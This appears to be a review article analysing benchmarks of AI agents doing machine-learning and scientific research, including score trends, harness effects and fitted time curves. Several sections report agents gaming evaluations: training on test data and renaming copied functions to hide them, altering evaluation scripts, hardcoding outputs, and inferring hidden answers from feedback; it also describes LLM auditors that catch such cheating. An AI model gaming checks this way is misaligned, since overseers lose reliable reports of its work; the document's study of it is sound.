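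Newer agents have passed 30%, at least on one of the four base models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports these results for Qwen3-4B:

| Agent | Score | Share of the gap to the official version closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.5% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 30.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.5% | 79% |
| None (official version) | 44.8% | 100% |

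Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four base models. The comparison with 79% is rough, because agents may find Qwen3-4B easier to train than the other three.

The official version is also an odd baseline, because its developers wanted it to be good at everything, while the agent trains for one test at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version at function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but lost at creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%.

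### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

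Going from 3x to 52x is 4.1 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. That is slightly faster than METR's fastest estimate for the time horizon, but they measure different things. Speed-ups multiply, so two independent improvements of 4x each give 16x, and a single good idea late in the process can add more than everything before it. The human figure doesn't measure how far a person would get in a week, so it isn't evidence that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a researcher. Anthropic also ran the test itself, on its own models, so this is weaker evidence than a result that outsiders have checked.

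### Why raw percentages mislead about speed

Equal gains in log-odds can produce different gains in raw score. A rise from 20% to 95% on one benchmark is a gain of 75 points, while a rise from 1% to 43% on another is a gain of 42. Both multiply the odds of success by about 76, which is a gain of 4.3 units in log-odds.

The table shows the repeated results on this scale and gives the months between model releases. The scores for models run in Claude Code come from *Claude Code*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard where the CORE-Bench team compares models.

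| Benchmark | Models | Score | Months | Gain in log-odds | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, all changes included | GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 | 21.5% to 95.5% | 18 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| CORE-Bench, in CORE-Agent (rebuilt in between) | GPT-4o to Opus 4.1 | 21.5% to 51.1% | 15 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| CORE-Bench, always in Claude Code | Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 | 46.7% to 77.8% | 6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| PostTrainBench, always in Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 9.9% to 23.2% | 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

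The second and third rows come from the same benchmark, but one slope is more than twice the other. Only the third row keeps the harness constant. In the second row, rebuilding CORE-Agent may have raised or lowered the later score, and the agent's detailed hints helped weak models but may hold back strong ones. The Claude Code figure in the third row is also very uncertain because it rests on one run of 45 tasks per model. Given sampling error alone, the gain could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3 units. Opus 4.1, released between the two models in that row, scored only 42.2%. On MLE-bench, the rise from 16.9% to 47% is 1.5 units in at most 14 months, but the harness also changed.

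Near the ceiling, log-odds become very sensitive to individual tasks. On a benchmark of 44 tasks, going from 20 solved tasks to 21 adds 0.09 to the log-odds, while going from 42 to 43 adds 0.72. When scores approach saturation, the slope therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, which are often the ones with faulty grading.

The scale also doesn't make benchmarks fully comparable. In Epoch's formula, the log-odds of a score rise in proportion to capability, but by a different factor for each benchmark, so the 2.4 for PostTrainBench and the 2.8 for CORE-Bench could reflect the same growth in ability. PostTrainBench's log-odds are only a rough guide, because its score is an average of test results and even the official models score far below 100%.

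### What else raised the scores

Of the 4.3 units gained on CORE-Bench, about 1.0 came from running Opus 4.5 in the rebuilt CORE-Agent, 1.6 from the switch to Claude Code and 1.8 from the corrected grading. The gains from the newer model and from Claude Code can't be fully separated, because Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 but lowered Opus 4.1's score from 51% to 42%. The team suspects that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code.

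Still, better models account for much less of the headline gain than it seems, and agents may have had the ability well before their scores reflected it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 26.7% in CORE-Agent. The same model scored 84.6% in Codex on the corrected tasks. Part of the 15-month climb to saturation, which Anthropic cites as evidence of how fast AI is improving, came from people finding out what existing models could already do.

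Changing the harness can raise scores as much as a year of new models does. When Siegel and colleagues first built CORE-Agent, a few days of work on prompts and an automatic check of the answer file raised GPT-4o's score from 6.7% to 21.5%. This gain of 1.3 units is as large as the later rise from GPT-4o to Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, while Opus 4.5 scored about the same in OpenCode and Claude Code.

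Nadgir and colleagues' logs show how a harness can make such a difference. On the corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of tasks in Codex and 51% in CORE-Agent. In Codex, it almost always took the answer from text output or calculated it. In CORE-Agent, it looked at an image of a figure in 56% of runs, often as a last resort after giving up on the code. Across all models and harnesses, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found and fixed the cause of an error, compared with 68% when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it.

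Larger budgets don't explain the rise on CORE-Bench. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a total cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, about half of what the same model cost in CORE-Agent. Raising the limit from $4 to $10 per task had improved GPT-4o's score on the practice tasks only from 26% to 31%. Spending could matter more on PostTrainBench, which fixes the GPU and the hours but not the spending on the agent. A full set of runs cost about $85 with Sonnet 4.5 and $600 to $750 with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped after two or three of its ten hours. Working for longer is a real improvement in an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent knows more about training models.

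Practice on similar tasks may soon have a larger effect on benchmark scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can train agents on records of how other agents solved them. An agent trained this way could really improve at post-training, but its PostTrainBench score would then be less useful for predicting its performance on research it hadn't practised.

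Finally, the answers may be available to the agent. Kaggle winners often publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data. Agents also look for answers during the test. Rank and colleagues had a language model check PostTrainBench runs for cheating, and it flagged 23 cases of training on test data among five newly tested agents. Twelve of these came from 84 runs of Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to hide where they came from. A flagged run gets only the base model's score, so the flagged cases lowered Opus 4.6's average, but any cheating the language model missed would have raised it.

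### From reproducing research to doing it

Agents' skill at reproducing results carries over to real papers. Nadgir and colleagues had five data scientists reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, in 50 randomly assigned sessions. Nobody had checked beforehand that all the papers could be reproduced. Sessions without AI took 2.1 times as long as sessions with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and the agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. Five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none with AI did, so the true speed-up is probably larger. But the five data scientists also co-wrote the study, and nobody verified that the reproduced results were correct.

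Siegel and colleagues reasonably call reproduction a necessary step towards agents that do novel research, since a researcher who can't get an existing method to run can't compare a new one with it. But an agent that can reproduce results may not be close to doing novel research, because every CORE-Bench task has a known answer, code that runs in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, and clearly labelled output.

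The selection also removes a hard part of reproduction, which is deciding whether the agent or the paper is wrong when their numbers differ. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for drawing only on projects already known to work, when more than half of reproduction attempts fail in some fields.

Agents are still poor at judging their own results. In repeated runs on the corrected CORE-Bench, agents in Codex solved 93% of tasks but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance. This does no harm on a benchmark with an answer key, but in original research, which has none, people would have to do all the checking.

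A script can also pass work that an expert would reject. Raghavendra and colleagues asked agents to reorganise existing code without changing what it does. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the time on automated tests alone, but pass rates were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower against a checklist of what a professional would expect, such as removing the old code.

PostTrainBench comes closer to original work, because no reference solution exists and the agent can use any method it likes. Every agent chose supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training on example answers, as its main approach. Only Claude models sometimes added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained learns from whether its own answers are correct. The agents spent their remaining effort on improving the data and settings, rewriting the training script up to ten times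 for a single task. This is useful research work, and agents' scores on it are rising quickly, but none of them had to find a new method to achieve those scores.

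## How scores grow over a day of work

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours but grades only what it hands in at the end. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracks the score throughout runs of at least 12 hours, showing how fast an agent improves its work and when the improvement slows. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, published the benchmark in July 2026.

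EdgeBench has 134 tasks, of which 39 are scientific or machine-learning problems. The rest cover software engineering, optimisation puzzles, office work such as financial analysis, formal mathematics and games. In one scientific task, the agent has to write a model of how a contaminant spreads through groundwater, then infer its source from a few noisy readings from monitoring wells. In another, it has to predict the remaining life of battery cells. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the team recorded human effort.

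### Hourly scores for five models

The agent works in one container, an isolated software environment with the task materials and tools for local tests. The hidden test data and the grading program are in a second container that the agent can't access. When the agent submits a solution, the second container runs the hidden tests and returns feedback, such as a score or a list of failed tests. The agent can keep working while it waits. The harness also grades a copy of the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the record includes progress between submissions. If the agent tries to stop early, the harness makes it continue.

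Zhu and colleagues scheduled three 12-hour runs of five models on every task. Including longer runs and side experiments, the study used about 38,000 hours of agent time. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After 2 h | After 6 h | After 12 h | Science and machine learning, after 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
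| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 33.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 |

Most of the progress comes early. After two hours, every model had reached at least 69% of its final score, and four of the five had reached about 75%. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points in the next two hours and only 0.4 in the last two.

The table also shows that GPT-5.5 scored as much after two hours as GPT-5.4 did after six, although OpenAI released them only seven weeks apart. Both ran in Codex with the same settings. GPT-5.4 had more service outages, but mostly after the sixth hour, so they can't explain much of the difference.

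The harness could explain some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On 14 tasks, the team tried a Codex mode in which the agent sets itself a goal and pursues it until it has validated the result. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 26.1 to 31.8 and GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1, which shrank the gap by about a third.

Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is even less certain. Opus could keep up to a million tokens of text in context before Claude Code compressed the history, compared with 256,000 for the GPT models in Codex. On 42 tasks, limiting Opus to 200,000 tokens lowered its 12-hour score by 4.4 points, more than its 2.9-point lead on the full benchmark.

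### A curve with three parameters

Zhu and colleagues fitted the average scores with

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where *S*(*t*) is the average of the best scores reached by time *t*. *S*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and *t*<sub>mid</sub> is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling. The exponent *β* sets how abruptly the rise happens. The formula can also be written as

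$$\ln\frac{S}{S_{\max} - S} = \beta \ln\frac{t}{t_{\text{mid}}}$$

so the log-odds of the score, measured against the ceiling instead of against 100, rise in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Each doubling of the time multiplies the odds by 2<sup>*β*</sup>. Near the ceiling, even a large increase in the odds adds few points, which is why the last hours of a run bring so little.

The curve explains at least 99.7% of the variation over 12 hours for each of the five models (R² ≥ 0.997). The team also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and R² was at least 0.993 in all of these fits.

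These numbers are less impressive than they look, because an average over hundreds of rising curves is bound to be smooth, and a formula with three adjustable parameters can follow almost any smooth curve that rises and levels off. Three other S-shaped formulas fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the chosen one. A straight line in log time fits clearly worse, with an error of 0.717. The data therefore show that progress slows even on a logarithmic time scale, but, as the team acknowledges, they aren't enough to single out this formula.

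As a stricter test, the team fitted each curve to only the first 6.5 hours and used it to forecast the rest of the 12 hours. The typical error was below one point for every model. However, the five models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so predicting no change would have missed the final scores by at most 4.5 points. The forecasts were more accurate than that, but they don't show that a few hours of data can predict what an agent would achieve in a week.

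The ceiling in particular is hard to estimate while a run is still improving. For Opus 4.8, a curve with a ceiling of 54 and a *β* of about 1.1 passes within half a point of the averages published for every second hour, and so does one with a ceiling of 58 and a *β* of about 0.7. The team's more frequent measurements should narrow this range. Even so, Zhu and colleagues treat the ceiling as valid only for the period they fitted, since longer runs might bring new parts of a task within reach.

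### Plateaus and jumps on single tasks

The smooth curve is an average over many tasks, so it is a poor guide to any single one. On the groundwater task, Opus 4.8 scored 7.5 after two hours, 28.5 after eight and 48.4 after 12, according to ByteDance Seed's leaderboard. It gained more in the last four hours than in the first four, and it was still improving when time ran out. GPT-5.4 rose only from 7.2 to 8.0 on the same task. On another task, inferring underground structures from gravity measurements, all five models ended between 13.8 and 17.5.

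The average curve would therefore be little help to a research group deciding whether to give an agent another six hours on a particular problem. Outsiders can't easily check how typical these cases are of science, because only four of the 39 scientific and machine-learning tasks are public, according to the project page for ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026).

Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation for why such different runs add up to a simple curve. They treat a task's score as a network of many small units, such as passed tests or proven lemmas. Each unit is either locked or unlocked, and unlocking one makes its neighbours easier to unlock. For example, once a program runs, the agent can start to debug it.

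Let *x* be the share of the reachable score that the agent has unlocked. New units unlock where the unlocked part of the network borders the locked part. If the network is well mixed, the influence across that border is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and at the end because little is left to unlock.

The second assumption is that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do. An agent that searches at a constant rate then needs, say, twice as long for each further step, so the difficulty it has reached grows with the logarithm of time. The two assumptions together give

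$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

and solving this equation gives the fitted curve.

This derivation is for one idealised task with very many units. The average over a benchmark follows the same formula only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, and the public results suggest that they don't. After two hours, GPT-5.5 had 98% of its final score on a vehicle-routing task but 23% on a machine-checked proof of Carleson's theorem. A simpler explanation that also fits is that agents solve different tasks at very different times, and the average curve just shows how those times are distributed, whether or not solving some parts of a task unlocks others. One of the rival formulas, with an error of 0.398 points, is based on nearly the same idea.

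### Continuous work against restarts

A rising curve doesn't prove that the agent is learning during the run. The published score is the best so far, so it can't fall when the agent makes a mistake, and repeated attempts will sometimes raise it by luck. While building the benchmark, the team saw an agent exploit this in the game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more, and after 311 submissions its best score was 1,501, but its average was 484.

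Zhu and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.8 scores higher with more time because it builds on its earlier work or because it gets more chances at a lucky result. They gave it 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result counted. It scored 43.0 when working continuously and 36.1 when restarting.

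The gap of 6.9 points shows that repeated luck can't account for all of the improvement. It also supports the theory's claim that earlier work makes later work easier. But the experiment doesn't show what carries over. An agent that starts again has to rebuild its program every two hours, and some tasks may need more than two hours of uninterrupted work. Giving an agent only the saved files, or only a summary of the earlier feedback, would help tell these causes apart.

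Restarts still reached 84% of the continuous score. Because the attempts are separate, someone with enough money could run six agents in parallel and get that result in two hours. The advantage of continuous work matters most when a project needs the best possible result and can wait for it.

Human experts pulled ahead of agents on RE-Bench when both got more time. EdgeBench can't show whether agents now gain as much from extra time as experts do, because it records how long experts worked but not how their scores grew. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate comparison on programming-contest problems, in which agents levelled off while strong human competitors kept improving.

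### Does learning speed double every three months?

The paper's second main claim is about the learning speed of successive models, which Zhu and colleagues define as the average number of points an agent gains within two hours, starting from its first attempt. They measure it on 18 tasks where models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100, so that newer models don't start with a large advantage. The comparison covers open and closed models released between September 2025 and May 2026, with three runs per task. The GPT models ran in Codex and all others in Claude Code.

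The trend line uses only the two fastest models at each release date. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. That is three doublings, or one every 74 days. The line through all the leading models is somewhat less steep, doubling about every three months. This is close to METR's fastest estimate for the time horizon, although the two quantities have different units and need not grow at the same rate.

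The doubling refers to how much new models gain in their first two hours, compared with earlier models. Within a run, the gains shrink from hour to hour, so TechNews' *資料枯竭危機有解？* (2026) was wrong to present the result as an agent learning faster the longer it works.

Doubling an agent's learning speed does not double what it achieves in a day. The table shows three invented agents whose scores follow the fitted formula with *S*<sub>max</sub> = 60 and *β* = 0.8.

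| Time to half the ceiling (*t*<sub>mid</sub>) | After 1 h | After 2 h | After 6 h | After 12 h | After 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 hours | 13 | 19 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 2 hours | 22 | 30 | 42 | 48 | 53 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 38 | 48 | 53 | 56 |

Going from the second row to the third halves *t*<sub>mid</sub>, so the agent reaches every score in half the time. Its one-hour score rises from 22 to 30, but its 12-hour score rises only from 48 to 53. To double the two-hour gain, as in the paper's definition, *t*<sub>mid</sub> has to fall much further, from 5.2 hours to one hour, and the 12-hour score then rises by a third, from 40 to 53. A higher ceiling would also increase the two-hour gain, so an increase in measured learning speed could come from either a higher ceiling or reaching the same ceiling sooner.

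The measure can't keep doubling for long either, because scores stop at 100. If an agent starts at 7 points and gains 30, its gain can double once more, to 60, but a second doubling, to 120, would exceed the scale. If the trend flattens on these 18 tasks, the cause may be the 100-point limit more than a slowdown in the agents' progress, and continuing the series would require harder tasks.

Zhu and colleagues draw a 95% band around the trend line but give the doubling time only as approximately three months. Measurement error in the oldest, slowest models has little effect on that estimate, even though the eightfold rise is calculated by dividing by a small gain. If GPT-5-Codex gained four points, for example, an error of one point in either direction would put the doubling time between 65 and 83 days.

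The small number of models is a bigger weakness. The fit covers about eight months and a few releases from each company, so one unusually strong or weak model at either end could change the slope considerably. The period also began when agents had just become able to work unattended for hours, so part of the rise may be a one-time gain from agents that no longer give up or get stuck. The ByteDance Seed leaderboard has the same five models as the paper, so it can't show whether the trend has continued with newer flagship models.

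It is also unclear how much of the gain is learning. Choosing tasks on which models' first attempts score similarly controls only for differences in knowledge that show up in those attempts. A model that knows more hydrology can make better use of the same error message, so its score will rise faster even if it is no better at learning in general. Choosing tasks this way may also favour those on which strong models happened to start badly, and these models would then gain more just by returning to their usual level.

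Still, newer models set a new best score with a larger share of their submissions, while submission counts rose only for the GPT models. This fits the team's view that newer agents make better use of each piece of feedback. GPT-5.5's threefold time saving over GPT-5.4 on the full benchmark also suggests rapid progress, and that result doesn't depend on the choice of 18 tasks.

### Feedback that most research lacks

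All of these results come from tasks with a judge that can measure how good the answer is. One 12-hour run by GPT-5.5 shows how much the agent relies on such a judge. The task was to recreate the published analysis of GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, from the original detector data. The judge scored five components separately: the waveform and the spectrogram from each of the two detectors, and the motion of the two black holes.

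The agent submitted 224 solutions, and 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its total rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mostly in jumps. Around the fifth hour, the component scores showed that the largest remaining gap was in the motion of the black holes. The agent concentrated on the masses in its model, and that component rose from 64 to 89. It then worked on the waveform from the Hanford detector and raised that score from 47 to 95.

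This is a sensible way to work, and people do the same when they can measure their error. But the physicists who first analysed the signal had no judge to show which part of their analysis was furthest from the truth, so they had to find out with simulations, consistency checks and arguments among themselves. EdgeBench also counts the best result across all submissions as the final score, with no separate final test. In the solar-panel experiment described earlier, the score fell when the team tested the selected program on new images, and some EdgeBench scores might also fall on new data.

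Detailed feedback can let an agent score well without doing the science. In an early version of a task on fluid flow, the judge returned the size of the error for each test case. One agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from these errors and submitted them as a lookup table, which got a perfect score of 1.000. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the tasks where they found such problems, limited the number of submissions and made the feedback less specific.

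The gravitational-wave run used no such trick, but it had a milder form of the same problem. Both spectrograms had final scores below 45, and the team attributes much of the total score to calibration and parameter search, which they don't consider a substitute for a coherent analysis of the detector data. A signal that nobody has analysed before would have no published result to calibrate against.

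## Attempts to beat published results

The judge in the gravitational-wave task measured how close an agent came to a published analysis. Several studies in 2026 set the harder target of beating the published result. Agents did this on every benchmark in one study, while in another the best agent clearly did it on fewer than one task in five. Much of the difference comes from what the agents start with and how long they can work.

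### Improving a published model

In AGENT4SCI, the test by Zhong and colleagues mentioned earlier, an agent has 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve a published scientific model. Its 25 tasks come from 20 machine-learning benchmarks in 11 fields and include cleaning up data from a dark-matter experiment, finding dead trees in images and designing RNA sequences.

The score is the relative improvement over the published best. For example, Opus 4.6 cut the error on a carbon-forecasting task from 0.604 to 0.515, a gain of 14.7%. The table shows each agent's average over the 20 benchmarks. Two of the agents ran again with extra written instructions, described below. The medians are calculated from the results for each benchmark.

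| Agent | Mean gain | Median gain | Mean with instructions | Median with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 20.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of the four agents beat the published best without human help. Because the best of the four was picked using the test results, some of the smallest gains, of 1% to 2%, may be luck. Opus 4.6 beat the published best on 18 benchmarks and GPT-5.4 on 16. Zhong and colleagues don't use the averages to rank the agents, because results vary from run to run.

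Two benchmarks account for much of Opus 4.6's average, with gains of 64.4% and 46.4%. The average gain on the other 18 is 5.4%. Relative gains also depend on the metric a benchmark uses. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a gain of 5.6%, but the same change expressed as an error rate, from 10% to 5%, is a gain of 50%.

Some of the published results were probably easy to beat. Half the benchmarks come from a 2025 conference, so other research groups had little time to improve on the published results. On ProteinGym, an older benchmark for predicting the effects of protein mutations, the best agent gained only 1.1%.

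The agents mostly used standard engineering methods. They adjusted learning rates, made networks deeper or wider, swapped in other known architectures and trained for longer. They rarely made changes that drew on the science of the particular problem.

### Evaluation gaming in the pilot

In the pilot mentioned earlier, evaluation gaming (raising a score without doing the task better) was severe in 5 of the 12 tasks. In some cases the agent reported the score on only a favourable part of the test set, or used test data to choose its settings. In others it changed the evaluation script or declared the official metric wrong. It also wrote final outputs directly into the code and copied predictions from earlier runs.

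An agent can produce a misleadingly high score without intending to deceive. Research code often lacks a clearly defined metric or a fixed split between training and test data, so the agent has to choose these itself while under instructions to raise the score. If it also reports its own result, nobody can tell whether the improvement is real or comes from a convenient choice.

The final protocol therefore splits the work between three agents. The first improves the model and sees only training and validation data. The second runs the submitted model on the hidden test set. The third, the auditor, checks the record of the run for misconduct. It flagged none of the runs. Because the auditor was Claude Opus 4.6, three different agents re-audited half of each agent's runs and reached the same verdicts. The auditors also caught every known case of cheating from the pilot.

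The hidden test set and the audits make the gains in the table more credible than scores the agent reports itself. The hidden test set probably helped more, because it made most of the tricks used in the pilot impossible, while the audits can only catch what a language model recognises as cheating.

### Tuning and insight in the power-flow task

The largest gain came from a task about electricity grids. The model has to predict the voltage at every node of a grid from the power that flows in and out. The laws of physics fix how voltage and power relate, so a correct answer makes the following mismatch zero at every node *i*:

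$$\Delta_i = S_i - V_i \sum_k Y_{ik}^{*} V_k^{*}$$

Here *S* is the net power that enters the grid at a node and *V* is the voltage, both complex numbers. *Y* describes the electrical connections between nodes, and the star marks a complex conjugate. The benchmark's metric, the power-balance loss, measures the average size of the mismatch. The published model scored 0.39.

Working on its own, Opus 4.6 lowered this to 0.14. It added a squared version of the metric to the training loss, raised a weighting coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3 and changed the learning-rate schedule. An engineer could make all of these changes without knowing anything about grids.

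With the extra instructions, Opus 4.6 reached 0.04 by using the formula's meaning. The mismatch depends only on the predicted voltages and the known inputs, so the network can learn from it without solved examples. The agent made the mismatch the main training objective, instead of the difference from known solutions. It also used the network's prediction as a first guess, then adjusted the voltages with the grid equations until the mismatch was close to zero.

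This is a real use of domain knowledge, but the benchmark's metric doesn't count the time the extra adjustment takes, which a grid operator would care about. Conventional solvers already find voltages that satisfy the equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. The adjustment brings back some of the calculation that the network was meant to avoid.

Zhong and colleagues wrote the instructions to correct three habits they had seen in the agents: presenting routine techniques as creative breakthroughs, leaving GPUs idle, and spending hours on small adjustments once something worked. In one document, they tell the agent to search the literature first and to act as a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on parameter tuning. In another, they explain how to keep the GPUs busy with the most ambitious experiments. An hourly checklist includes the question of whether a domain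 expert would be interested in the current approach.

The instructions doubled Opus 4.6's mean gain, but its median gain rose only from 5.6% to 8.5%, so the benefit was concentrated in some of the benchmarks. They also helped some models more than others. On the power-flow task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 by default and 0.44 with the instructions, which is worse than the published model. But it reached a nearly perfect solution in a three-day run on a harder version of the task.

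The agents evidently had some relevant knowledge that they didn't use by default. But people had to notice the bad habits and write the corrections. The comparison doesn't show which of the three documents mattered. If later models gain less from such instructions, that may be because they no longer have those habits.

### Working without the published method

An agent that starts from the published code only needs to find an improvement. In *NatureBench*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by withholding the paper and its method. They selected 90 tasks from about 5,500 articles in Nature-family journals, covering areas such as protein biology, cell data and molecular design. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem. It has four hours, at most one GPU and no web search.

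The comparison with the published result uses a relative gap:

$$g = \pm\frac{m - m_{\text{pub}}}{|m_{\text{pub}}|}$$

where *m* is the agent's result and *m*<sub>pub</sub> the published one. The sign is chosen so that a positive gap always means the agent did better. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, matched or beat the published result on 43 tasks (47.8%) and beat it by more than 10% on 16 (17.8%). Its median gap was −0.007, so its typical result was less than 1% worse than the paper's.

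The 10% threshold makes the 17.8% figure hard to interpret. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.92, even a perfect score is only 8.7% better and can't count as a clear improvement. On the other hand, agents can submit many times and see their exact score on the hidden test data each time, an advantage they didn't have in AGENT4SCI. A language model checks the runs for shortcuts afterwards, and it rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's 90 submissions and none from Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

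Another experiment suggests that knowing the published method might not have helped much. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the source papers and told it to reproduce their methods, it came within 5% of the published result on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it had matched or beaten the result on 33. The team attributes the failed reproductions to the agent's weaknesses and to the resource limits, which allowed four hours on one GPU for work that may have taken a research group months.

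Yet they attributed 45.1% of failures in ordinary runs by ten of the models to a poor choice of method, and 24.4% to too little time or computing power. These problems can overlap, since an agent with four hours may choose a weak method because it is quick to run.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) has a similar design for machine-learning research. Its 20 tasks come from 17 papers and include forecasting time series, predicting the properties of molecules and answering questions about a text. Agents had 24 hours on one H200 GPU, without starter code or any information about the published method or score. On four tasks, at least one run beat the best published score, but only 1.6% of all results did so, and more than 40% of submissions were invalid.

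| Benchmark | Agent starts with | Limit per run | Success against published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT4SCI | Paper, code and the best published model | 12 h, eight GPUs | At least one of four agents ahead on all 20 benchmarks |
| NatureBench | Data and task description | 4 h, up to one GPU | Best agent level or ahead on 43 of 90 tasks, and more than 10% ahead on 16 |
| AIRS-Bench | Data and task description | 24 h, one GPU | At least one run ahead on 4 of 20 tasks |

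The AIRS-Bench results, which come from older models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, are already out of date. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that a newer research agent averaged 0.231 on the code-generation task, where the published best was 0.187 and the earlier baseline averaged 0.002. The new agent's best score on finding relevant code was 0.577, below the published 0.611. It also got a perfect score on a task about what pronouns refer to, but the paper warns that perfect scores usually come from unfair solutions. The agent's design also changed, so the gains can't be credited to better models alone.

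### Automated alignment researchers against 28 people

A published result doesn't show what a researcher could achieve with the same data and limited time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares agents with people more directly. The task is to train a small language model to stop showing one of ten unwanted behaviours, such as deception, complying with jailbreaks, or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

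The score is the share of the gap the new training method closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each behaviour has three to five benchmarks, and the team combines their scores with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would give 40%. If the method makes no progress on any one benchmark, the combined score is zero. A method also fails if it significantly reduces the model's general abilities.

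Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and post the result where the others can see it. A monitor checks the code before each run and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the team implemented each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

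However, the people each wrote down a method without seeing any results, so they could not fix it when it failed, while the agents tested about 150 methods per behaviour and kept the best. Picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also biases the agents' result upwards. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, which can easily happen with a first attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison of people and agents.

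Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for people. This makes the gap look larger because the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six people's ideas. According to the same summary, the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human idea.

The improvement over the untrained models is better supported. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, though all the agents had read the same literature.

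In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

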